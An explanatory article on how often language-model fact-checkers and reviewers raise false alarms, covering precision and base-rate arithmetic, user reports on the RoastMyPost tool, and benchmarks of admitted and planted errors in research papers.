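# Fact-checking and feedback by language models: how often flagged errors are wrong, and when a person should review them

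## What an error flag is and how its reliability is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a text and list the passages that look wrong. People now use them to check essays, encyclopedia articles, research papers and software. Spelling and grammar checkers have done a narrow version of this job for decades, but a language model can also flag a date, a calculation, a citation or a step in an argument. A flag is a single statement by a checker that a particular passage contains an error. If the passage is correct, the flag is a false alarm, or false positive. A writer who runs a draft through a tool such as RoastMyPost, which attaches comments to blog posts, gets correct flags and false alarms mixed together and has to decide how many to believe.

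How often flagged errors are wrong depends partly on the checker, and at least as much on the text and on what the evaluators counted as an error.

### Facts, consistency and quality

"Checking" a text can mean three different jobs, and a model that does one well may do another badly.

A checker may have to compare a claim with evidence outside the text, for example to confirm that a cited paper exists or that a dataset is as large as stated. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published machine-learning papers. It flagged one paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the knowledge must have come from its training. Such flags are only as reliable as the outside evidence, and the lack of a record is weak evidence. In *HALLMARK*,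 Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for invented references and found that models with access to bibliographic databases tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it, although real papers are routinely missing from one database or another.

Checking a text for internal consistency needs no outside evidence. Another paper in the sample of Bianchi and colleagues gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, a contradiction that a reader can see without knowing anything about optimisation. The contradiction alone does not show which number is wrong. Checking a large body of text for consistency also takes much longer than an ordinary fact-check, which can stop at the first source that supports a claim, because the search must continue until it finds a contradiction or has covered all the text. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies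 in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that looks for Wikipedia statements that contradict each other. In one example, a French nobleman received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, while a Wikipedia table dates the title's creation to 23 years earlier.

Judgments of quality, such as whether a result is new, an argument convinces or a section is clear, often can't be checked against a fact. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues inserted errors into research papers to see which AI reviewers would notice them. They left novelty and significance out of the test because such questions generally lack a clear ground truth. Some criteria of quality are easier to define than others. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) covers language models that assess engineering requirements against a list of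 written criteria. Their false-alarm rates run from zero for correctness and appropriateness to a median of 9% for completeness, and higher still for conformance, so one overall figure would not describe any of the criteria very well.

### The four outcomes

When a claim is either true or false, checking it has four possible outcomes, because the checker can flag or pass a claim of either kind. Suppose a text makes 100 claims, 3 of them false. The checker flags 2 of the 3 false claims and 5% of the 97 true ones, or about 5.

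| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 (right flags) | 5 (false alarms) | 7 |
| Not flagged | 1 (missed error) | 92 (rightly left alone) | 93 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Nearly every published figure on the reliability of checkers divides one of these numbers by another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or detection rate | of all errors present, the share that the checker flags | 2 of 3, or 67% |
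| Precision | of all flags, the share that is right | 2 of 7, or 29% |
| False-positive rate per claim | of all correct claims, the share that the checker flags | 5 of 97, or 5% |
| False discovery rate | of all flags, the share that is wrong; one minus precision | 5 of 7, or 71% |

So 5% and 71% are both correct error rates for the same checker on the same text. The checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and a person who reviews its flags will find that 71% of them are wrong.

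Accuracy, the share of all claims the checker sorts correctly, is of little help. The checker in the example gets 94 out of 100 claims right, but a checker that never flags anything would get 97. *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, by Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues, makes this point about grammar checkers. In a collection of learners' essays with errors in 13% of the prepositions, a program that always answered "no error" would be 87% accurate.

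For a real text, a person can fill in the top row of the table by going through the flags and deciding whether each one is right, which is called adjudication. Missed errors are harder to count because nothing marks them. Researchers therefore often insert errors themselves (planted errors) and count how many the checker finds. Bianchi and colleagues adjudicated 316 flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

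The cell for correct claims that the checker leaves alone is hard to fill, because it is not obvious how many claims a text contains. Chodorow and colleagues ask how many correct decisions a grammar checker should get credit for in the sentence "He is fond beer" once it has found the missing "of", since there are several other gaps between words where no preposition belongs. In one of their made-up cases, a checker raises 18 false alarms over 60 correct positions. Adding 100 more positions that no program could get wrong raises accuracy from 54% to 77% and lowers the false-positive rate per claim from 30% to 11%, although the flags are unchanged. They advised publishing all four counts and explaining what went into the total. Precision and the false discovery rate avoid the problem because they are calculated from the flags alone, which is probably why they tend to be used in studies of long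 research papers.

### One name for several quantities

In statistics, the false-positive rate is the share of correct items that a test wrongly flags. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger use the term in that sense. Zubeldia and colleagues take the flags on papers without planted errors and use the term for the share of those flags that their adjudication found clearly false, which is a false discovery rate.

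The difference matters because similar "false-positive rates" can imply very different shares of wrong flags. Skepthical, the reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, had a "false-positive rate" of 2.8% on astrophysics papers, meaning that about 3 flags in 100 were clearly false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a "false-positive rate" of 5.0% in tests by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger. But they calculate that only about 16% of its flags would be right among real conference submissions, where they estimate that about 2% of references are invented.

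A false discovery rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a longer and more structured prompt for machine-learning papers, its false alarms on clean copies fell from 12 to 9. Its flags fell by a larger proportion, from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

Some papers use other definitions. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), on language models that sort software vulnerabilities by urgency, counts as a false positive any rating more severe than the reference answer, even though the vulnerability is real. FDR normally stands for false discovery rate, but Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, uses it for "false decisive rate", the share of criticisms of accepted papers that an AI reviewer treats as grounds for rejection. Because definitions vary, it helps to check the denominator of any quoted percentage.

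### Why a cleaner text gets worse flags

If 2 of the 3 false claims in the text are corrected and the same checker is run again, it still has a two-in-three chance of catching the remaining error and still flags 5% of the true claims, of which there are now 99. On average, that gives 0.67 right flags and 4.95 wrong ones. Although the checker is just as good as before, about 88% of its flags are now wrong, up from 71%.

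The base rate is the share of claims that are wrong before any checking. Only the base rate changes in the next table.

| False claims in 100 | Right flags (average) | False alarms (average) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 23% |
| 7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 100% |

The general rule is short. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate per claim *f*,

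precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

or, as a ratio,

right flags : false alarms = (*r* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*)).

Only *r*/*f* depends on the checker. In the example it is about 13, so the checker is about 13 times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one. That is a respectable ratio, but true claims outnumber false ones by 32 to 1 in the first version of the text and by 99 to 1 in the corrected one, so most flags in both versions fall on true claims.

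A well-edited text therefore yields a smaller share of correct flags than a sloppy one. If a careful author finds that most of a checker's flags are wrong and a careless author finds that most are right, both may be describing the same tool accurately. The case for having a person review the flags thus depends on the text as well as the tool.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, with results close to the invented numbers. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. The other 21 flags, 48% of the total, were wrong. Yet the false-positive rate per claim was about 3%, because those 21 were among 677 facts with no confirmed contradiction. The base rate of contradictions was at least 3.3%, since CLAIRE may have missed some.

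Benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing systems, can hide the effect because they contain so many errors. In the main test set of Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, more than half of the references are false, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results work out to a precision of about 92%. With the same recall and false-positive rate per claim, its precision at a base rate of 2% is the 16% already mentioned.

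Finding more of the errors does little to raise precision when errors are rare. In the 100-claim text with 3 errors, perfect recall would lift precision only from 29% to 38%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, with recall unchanged, would lift it to 67%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on models that label content for breaches of a written policy, gives an extreme example in which one item in a thousand breaks the policy and a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Citation checkers have the same problem. In the tests of Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false references but also flagged 70% of the valid ones, so at a 2% base rate fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught under half of the false references but would still be the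 better tool for anyone who has to read the flags. This is why there is interest in adding a verification pass, which rechecks each flag and drops those that fail.

The arithmetic assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the text changes, but they may not. Editing removes the obvious errors first, and Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection rates are generally higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones, so recall is probably lower on a polished text than on a rough draft. The false-positive rate also varies with the subject. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references in the main test by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, and 76% of valid references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them presumably too recent for its training data. For a careful text on a recent topic, the table above probably overstates how reliable the flags are.

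### Rates per document

Some studies count documents instead of claims and report the share with at least one flag. This share is nearly uninformative for long texts, because even a good checker is likely to flag at least one correct claim. If a checker flags each correct claim with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text of *n* correct claims is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 5% per claim, that chance is 40% for 10 claims and over 99% for 100. At 1% per claim, it is 63% for 100 claims and over 99% for 500.

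Bianchi and colleagues report that 2,481 of their 2,500 papers, or 99.2%, had at least one flag. The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper, and at that rate about 99% of papers would have at least one if flags fell on them at random. The percentage would be the same if every flag were false, but the adjudication of the 316 flags showed that most were not. Longer papers also have more room for errors, so for one of the conferences the researchers repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper.

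A rate per document is useful when a single flag has consequences. If a conference rejects any paper with an invented reference, for example, this rate gives the share of authors who would face an accusation.

### Flags that are partly right

In practice, many flags are neither right nor wrong, though the discussion so far has treated every flag as one or the other. How researchers classify these flags can change a result more than the choice of checker does.

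A flag can be correct but trivial. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The raters first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged its significance, and if it mattered at least a little, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scale of significance ran from points that would meaningfully improve the paper, through typos and matters of style, down to remarks that the reviewer should have left out. On average, 86% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2 were correct, but only 60% were correct, fully significant and well supported. Either figure could be reported as its precision. For the best human reviewer of each paper, the figures were 92% and 48%, so human reviewers also made many correct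 criticisms that were less than fully significant or poorly supported.

The number of flags falls in a similar way in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, where people confirmed 263 of 316 flags as real mistakes but considered only 86 substantive, meaning that the mistake might change a result or mislead a reader. Those 86 are 27% of all flags, but the researchers had picked papers in which the checker had reported something substantive, so the share is probably lower in an average paper.

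A flag can also name a real defect and get its severity wrong. In the same sample, the checker labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the human reviewers agreed on 62. The checker can also underrate a mistake. It rated a false statement about the product of two covariance matrices as minor, but the human reviewer thought it substantive. Overrating seems more typical of AI peer review. Jin compared four review systems, in six configurations, with the official reviews of 48 machine-learning papers. Most configurations treated between 25% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive. The study counted none of the official reviewers' concerns about those papers as decisive, because the area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh the reviews, had accepted the papers. Those percentages are rough, because area chairs make mistakes and Jin had to infer severity from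 the wording of the review for most of the systems. Still, an author who takes such a review at face value could spend a month on a minor problem.

Judging a flag sometimes requires interpretation. In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, two scientists rated the same criticisms and agreed 86% of the time on whether they were correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant they were. Trained annotators disagree even about grammar. Chodorow and colleagues describe two who filled in missing prepositions and agreed on 75% of them. When the same two marked preposition errors in learners' writing, a checker's measured precision shifted by as much as 10% depending on whose marks served as the answer key. For citations, the definition itself is disputed. A reference to a real paper that names the wrong conference is inaccurate, but Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that conferences have not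 agreed on whether it counts as a hallucinated reference, and the answer changes which checker performs best.

The false discovery rate depends on how researchers count debatable flags. Suppose a checker raises 20 flags, of which 12 are right, 3 are false and 5 are debatable. The rate is 15% if researchers keep the 5 in the total without counting them as false, 20% if they drop them, and 40% if they count them as false. Zubeldia and colleagues use a lenient method, in which they set aside points that are open to interpretation before adjudication and report flags judged "ambiguous" separately from the false ones.

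Chodorow and colleagues favour weighted counts for contentious errors, so that a flag accepted by four judges out of five counts as 0.8 of a correct flag and 0.2 of a false alarm. This is fairer than forcing a yes-or-no verdict, but it requires several judges for every flag. Scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings for Kim, Yoon and colleagues, and only 27 of the 82 papers had a second rater.

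## What users report about false alarms and their causes

People who use an error checker usually read through the flags on their own text and remember the ones that were wrong, so their reports can't supply an error rate. But they know what they meant to say, so they can often tell why a flag is wrong, which an error rate doesn't show. User reports about RoastMyPost, the blog-post checker mentioned at the start, are unusually informative, partly because its maker answered many of them in public.

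Ozzie Gooen's group, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), released the tool on 17 December 2025. QURI designed it mainly for writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites where long, argumentative posts are common. It is free for ordinary use. A user pastes in a post or its web address and gets comments in the margin a few minutes later.

### How RoastMyPost produces a flag

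RoastMyPost is a set of separate evaluators, and the user picks which to run. The descriptions below follow *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025), in which Gooen himself lists each evaluator's weaknesses.

| Evaluator | Method | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Check | Looks up a limited number of claims with Perplexity, an AI search service, then judges them | Little context; often gets stuck on narrow disputes |
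| Fallacy Check | Looks for errors from a list of types, without web search | Overly critical; sometimes misses key context |
| Spell Check | Decides between British and American spelling, then looks for mistakes | Often wrong about which spelling applies |
| Math Check | Recalculates with ordinary software, and falls back on a language model | Mostly limited to simple arithmetic |
| Link Check | Requests each linked page, without a language model | Many sites block automated requests; ignores whether the page is relevant |
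| EA Epistemic Auditor | Reads the whole post with one simple prompt and makes up to five comments | No web search; rough |

Link Check shows that a false alarm doesn't require a language model. If a site blocks automated requests, a working link can look dead.

Most of the other evaluators follow a fixed sequence, and at release they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for almost all of their model calls. The software first splits the post into chunks, then checks each one separately, many at the same time. This keeps the wait short and produces a long list of comments. In the Fallacy Check, a last step takes all the comments and the full post, deletes the weak comments and writes a summary.

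This design predictably causes false alarms, because the model checks the introduction without the argument that supports it five pages later. The last step has the whole post, so it can delete the mistaken comment. It is much less able to fix a missed error. If two distant passages contradict each other, neither chunk looks wrong by itself, so there may be no comment for the last step to keep. The model could miss the contradiction in the paper that gave two different numbers of optimisation steps if those numbers were in different chunks.

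Gooen told an early user that it was hard to catch the important errors without flagging too much, and that he had put catching them first because he assumed too many flags were better than too few. That is sensible for a private draft, because an author who knows the subject can dismiss a bad flag in seconds, while a missed error stays in the post. It becomes less sensible as the list grows and people stop reading carefully, and it fails if the flags go to readers who can't tell which ones to dismiss.

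Gooen made the same distinction in his announcement. He considered the tool well suited to flagging issues for human review but too unreliable for its results to count as publicly authoritative. He called the false-positive rate "significant" but didn't give a number. He described two of the uses he hoped for as aspirational: a research group screening its posts before publication, and an author linking to a good evaluation as a badge of trust.

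### What the first users found

The tool caught real errors. It flagged a superfluous "the" in one user's post, along with a claim that the layers of a language model operate in parallel, when only the operations within a layer do. No spelling checker would find the second error. Another user thought the tool was excellent on typos and found some of its other comments useful, but said that an awful lot of them came from simplistic misunderstandings, and that giving the post to Claude had been more helpful overall. A third planned to keep using the tool and recommended switching off the Fallacy Check, which very often flagged passages that contained no fallacy.

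Even a wrong flag can be useful. Anthony DiGiovanni, who tried the tool on drafts of philosophical posts, listed several kinds of bad comment in February 2026 but said they helped show how readers might misunderstand him. If a model misreads a paragraph, a hurried person may misread it too, so the author may have reason to rewrite it even if it contains no error.

The most detailed complaint came from Aidan Kankyoku, who had run a post about animal advocacy through the tool. Most of the flags he opened were misunderstandings, and he thought almost none required an edit. Gooen looked at the results and found that the Fact Check had confirmed most of the claims it investigated. Both observations can be correct, because when a text has few factual errors, most flags can be wrong even if the tool judges most claims correctly. Kankyoku replied that a tool isn't helpful to an author if it recognises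 most true facts, mistakes some of them for false ones and finds few real errors, which seems right for his post.

These accounts are decent evidence of the kinds of mistakes that checkers make, but weak evidence of how often current checkers make them. They come from about ten people who chose to try the tool and then write about it. None of them checked and counted every flag on a post, so their reports can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Kankyoku attributed about 60% of the bad flags to the Fallacy Check and about 40% to the Fact Check, but didn't give the share of all flags that were bad. The users were also judging criticism of their own writing, which people tend to dismiss too quickly. The models are also out of date. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which came several releases after Sonnet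 4.5, first in that company's overall ranking.

### Why correct passages get flagged

Missing context was the most common complaint. The user with the error about layers also received repeated flags for wild leaps of logic in the introduction, although the second half of the post justified them. Similarly, the tool labelled one of Kankyoku's sentences a hasty generalisation, although he spent most of the post supporting it. Another sentence received one flag for missing context about a study and a second flag confirming that the link in the sentence supplied that context.

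Chunking explains much of this, though the last step of the Fallacy Check should have removed at least some of these comments. Gooen conceded that it needed a lot more work and tuning. One likely difficulty is that the step checks a long list of comments against a long post in a single pass. Rechecking each comment separately against the full text would be more thorough but cost more.

Paying for the model to read the whole post may not be enough either, because connecting the passages takes a better model. One of the two evaluators DiGiovanni used, the EA Epistemic Auditor, reads the whole post, yet he still got flags for "hidden assumptions" that his drafts addressed explicitly. He didn't say which evaluator produced which comment, so this is only weak evidence that a model can be given the relevant passage and fail to use it.

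A second cause is that a model's knowledge ends at its training date. The Fallacy Check flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent, although both had come out in the summer of 2025, months before the tool's release. Gooen had left out web search to save money, so the evaluator could not look them up. GPT-5.1 had similar trouble with valid references to recent papers in the tests by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger.

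A newer model has a later training cutoff, but a post about last month's news will usually be more recent still, so the model may flag correct details as errors. Search fixes this for anything with a public record. A simpler fix would be to instruct the model never to flag a name merely because it is unfamiliar, though it would then miss some invented names.

Shallow searches also cause mistakes. The Fact Check disputed Kankyoku's statement that an organisation called ICAW uses aggressive tactics. According to Gooen, the tool ran a short search and found nothing interesting beyond official sources, which deny such tactics, whereas a smart agent would have looked further. A few more searches might have settled the matter, but each would have added to the cost. Few organisations describe their own tactics as aggressive, so a careful checker would also have given the official denial little weight,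 even if it had found nothing else.

More searching would probably have helped less with another flag on the same post, in which the Fact Check claimed that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Gooen guessed that it had confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. For animals that live only a few weeks or months, the yearly number killed can be several times the number alive on a given day, so mixing the two can make a comparison badly wrong. Extra searches would have turned up more figures of both kinds, but the checker still needed to distinguish between them, which depends on the model.

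Some of the strangest flags came when the Fact Check failed to distinguish what an author asserts from what the author quotes, imagines or attacks. When one user quoted *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, the tool treated the user as believing that the scenario's company, OpenBrain, was real. Kankyoku described a majority view in order to criticise it as unscientific, and the tool flagged the view as unscientific. It marked another user's main thesis as false and cited as proof most of the arguments that the post set out to rebut. DiGiovanni found that when he wrote that a claim had no empirical support, the tool could object that his statement had no empirical support.

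Part of the reason may be that fact-checking software has to extract a claim from a post to look it up, and can easily lose words such as "critics argue" or "in this scenario". More searching can't fix that and may make it worse. For example, a thorough search for OpenBrain would confirm that no such company exists, which would seem to support the mistaken flag. A better model should help, and so should recording who makes each claim before looking it up. In Kankyoku's case, the sentences directly before and after the claim would have given enough context.

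The last cause is an instruction that presupposes errors. The Fallacy Check gives the model a list of error types and asks it to find examples, which makes it less likely to answer "none." The comments users received fit this explanation. The Fact Check rated one statement only partially true, although the user considered it the entire point of the post. The statement was that a paper shows language models can use filler tokens (extra text with no content) to improve their performance. DiGiovanni received objections to the hedging in his drafts and to sections he had written to prevent misreadings. One user compared the tone to what a chatbot might produce if told that some idiot had written the post and asked to explain why it was wrong.

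The evidence for this cause is indirect, because no user reported running the same evaluator with a neutral instruction. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a more structured prompt, the number of flags fell by nearly half but the share of false ones rose, which fits this explanation only partly. Wording clearly affects how much a model flags, but it is less certain whether it makes the remaining flags more trustworthy. Rewriting a prompt takes little effort, and Gooen has already scaled the Fallacy Check back, though a milder instruction will also miss some real errors. A stronger model or a bigger budget would not remove the problem if the instruction stayed the same, because a stronger model can also find more objections to a sound paragraph.

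Cost was the main obstacle in 2025. Gooen tried Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, for the Fallacy Check and found that it gave slightly better results but cost much more. His group also tested agents, which decide what to look up next, and he reported that they were substantially slower and more expensive for marginal gains. He estimated that a deep review by an agent with a top model might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words.

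Prices have fallen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, a model from that September, at about 15% of the cost per task. At these prices, a checker built today can reread the whole post for each flag and search several times per claim. That should reduce false alarms caused by missing context, old knowledge and shallow search. It will help less with misread quotations, and it won't help with false alarms that come from prompting the model to find faults.

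### How often models guess

When the Fallacy Check flagged GPT-5 as nonexistent, the model lacked the relevant knowledge but gave a verdict anyway. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures a related problem with a benchmark of 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models may decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

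In autumn 2026, the leading models differed enormously on this measure.

| Model | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the denominator isn't the total number of answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in which wrong answers count against right ones. Together, the rate and this score imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, which is over three times as many wrong answers.

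Newer models don't reliably guess less. On the original version of the test, Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of RoastMyPost's flags, had a rate of 48%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't comparable with these figures, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Models guess partly because of how developers have long graded them. A test that rewards correct answers and has no penalty for wrong ones encourages a model to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A checker that gets credit for every error it finds and loses nothing for a false alarm has much the same incentive.

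All these figures measure how models answer questions, which is a different task from checking claims. The benchmark requires a model to produce a fact, while a checker assesses a claim someone else has made, often with the help of a search engine. A model that often guesses on the benchmark might still let an unfamiliar claim pass, and one that readily declines to answer might raise many false alarms if the software around it turns every "could not confirm" into a flag. The guessing rate is probably most relevant to evaluators that work from memory, as the Fallacy Check did, but even there it can't be converted into a false-positive rate. Measuring that rate requires running the checker on texts whose errors are already known.

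## Benchmarks with known errors

To test a checker on known errors, researchers need a list of the errors in each text. They can collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake, or plant mistakes in existing papers.

Admitted errors are real and were subtle enough for the people who wrote the paper to miss. They are also scarce, and because the admission is usually public, a model may have seen it in training or may find it by searching. Planted errors are easy to produce, and researchers can choose their kind and severity. A model also can't find a notice about them by searching, an advantage that *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives for its own benchmark of planted contradictions. But nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones people make.

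Both kinds of answer key are incomplete. A paper with one listed error probably contains others, so a flag that matches nothing in the key may still be right. How a study treats such flags largely determines the false discovery rate it reports.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe SPOT, an early benchmark of admitted errors, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They started from withdrawal notices on arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication, and from PubPeer, where readers criticise published ones. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could spot it from the paper alone. SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors, including 37 wrong equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 sets of numbers that don't match between text, tables and figures.

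OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested in the spring of 2025. It found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%. Taken at face value, that precision means about 94% of its flags were wrong.

That figure is too harsh, because SPOT counts every flag outside its list as false, even if it is right. The two percentages imply that o3 raised about 3.8 flags per paper, while SPOT lists 1.1 errors per paper. A checker that raised the same number of flags, all of them correct, would have a precision of at most 29%.

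Son and colleagues defend the rule with two case studies, in which experts checked the flags that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on a mathematics paper and a materials-science paper. Most were misunderstandings. For example, o3 flagged the materials paper for recommending an acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M but using 0.2 M, when the lower figures are for the final mixture and the higher one is for the acid before mixing. The experts found only one correct flag outside the list. Gemini flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram that should have been in square metres, an error by a factor of 10,000, and SPOT counts that flag as a false alarm. The case studies suggest that many of the flags were wrong, but two papers are weak support for a rule that covers 83.

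A second set of admitted errors shows the effect of SPOT's rule more clearly. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) ran the same version of o3 on 245 withdrawn papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, and allowed it up to five flags per paper. o3 flagged the admitted error in 48.2% of the papers. Because it raised 4.8 flags per paper, its precision under SPOT's rule would be about 10%. Zhang and Abernethy instead counted a flag as correct only if both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it to be right. This gave a precision of 29.5% for the same flags, about three times as high.

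The models used as judges gave different results. Gemini alone would have accepted 55% of o3's flags, and o3 alone would have accepted 37%. By Gemini's judgment, o3 had found the admitted error in 80.4% of papers, but by o3's own judgment it had done so in 50.2%. In one case, a checker had flagged an unnumbered equation, the author had withdrawn the paper over equation 13, and Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Most of o3's flags on such papers were probably wrong in 2025, but the exact share depends on the judge.

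### Google's retest and the cost of repeated runs

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, a set of 29 errors in 26 papers. A single call to the model found 16 of the errors (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which is built on the same model and which authors have also tried at two conferences, found 26 (89.7%).

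Google's researchers print these results next to SPOT's 21.1%, but the numbers aren't comparable. In SPOT, a flag counts only if it gives the right location and a model confirms that it describes the listed error. The retest used a looser grader, which accepts any logically equivalent description, and a person then checked each grade. The retest's method is arguably better, since a checker shouldn't be marked down for its wording, but it raises the score.

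The 21.1% also covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images. In four attempts, o3 found none of the duplicated images but 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Much of the apparent jump from 21% to 55% therefore comes from leaving out the images. The newer system may also have drawn on the withdrawal notices, which are public. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web search for this reason, whereas PAT normally uses search in its last step.

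The retest does not measure precision because the grader looked only for the known error in each report. A report with that error among 5 flags scored the same as one with it among 50.

PAT first uses one model to divide the paper into segments by theme, such as the experiments or the theory, and to assign more computing time to the difficult ones. Reviewing agents then check one segment each, with the whole paper as context, which most of RoastMyPost's evaluators lacked. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. This extra work seems to make PAT less likely to accept false claims. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, a single model call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidates the main theorem.

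A simpler way to find more errors is to run one model many times and pool the flags. Jayaram and colleagues object that this leaves the reader with too many flags to check. In their example, each run raises 10 flags and has a 10% chance of including a valid critical error, so ten runs give about 100 flags for one such error.

Ten runs find the error once on average, but if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. About a third of the time, a person would read 100 flags without finding the error. The share of useful flags also falls, because repeat findings of the same error add nothing. Ten runs yield an average of 0.65 distinct critical errors per 100 flags, compared with 1 per 100 for a single run. The fall would be smaller if false alarms also repeated, because the reader could skip the duplicates.

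Studies disagree on whether running a model several times finds more errors. On SPOT, four runs of o3 raised the share of errors found from about a fifth to 38%. The runs found nearly twice the errors but produced four times the flags, so a reader had to check about twice as many flags for each error found. But Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran newer models three times each, and the repeated runs found no additional errors. Newer models may be more consistent, in which case rerunning them mostly costs money. Litvak didn't vary the settings that control how random a model's answers are.

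Pooling different models catches more errors than using the best one alone, because they miss different errors. In Litvak's benchmark, the best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues found that the best model detected 71.6% of errors and six models together detected 83.3%.

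Using more systems again means more reading. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, while the eleven systems in his ranking made about 3,600 in total, or 360 per paper, and few authors would read that many. The extra 22 errors came with about 3,100 extra comments, or 140 per error before merging duplicates. Some of the other comments are surely right about errors that Litvak didn't plant, and a person could get most of the benefit by stopping after two or three systems.

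### How difficulty changes the detection rate

Detection rates for planted errors run from near zero to over 80%, depending partly on the models and partly on how hard the researchers make the errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error, so he made it harder by deleting information from the papers as well as altering it. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. One of them removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had reported only favorable results.

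*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) systematically filtered out easy errors. The researchers had a model pick out the central claims of a machine-learning paper and rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. The same model then judged whether the error was too easy and, starting afresh, searched the altered paper for it. The researchers discarded errors that failed either step, which left only 39% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5. After some further losses for technical reasons, the benchmark had 713 papers with one error each. People who examined 118 of the planted errors judged 110 to be valid.

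GPT-5 did best on FLAWS, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten passages per paper. The GPT-5 checker of Bianchi and colleagues found 60% of a different set of planted errors, and the filtering probably explains much of the gap. A low score on FLAWS shows that current models tend to miss some errors, but not what share of ordinary errors they miss.

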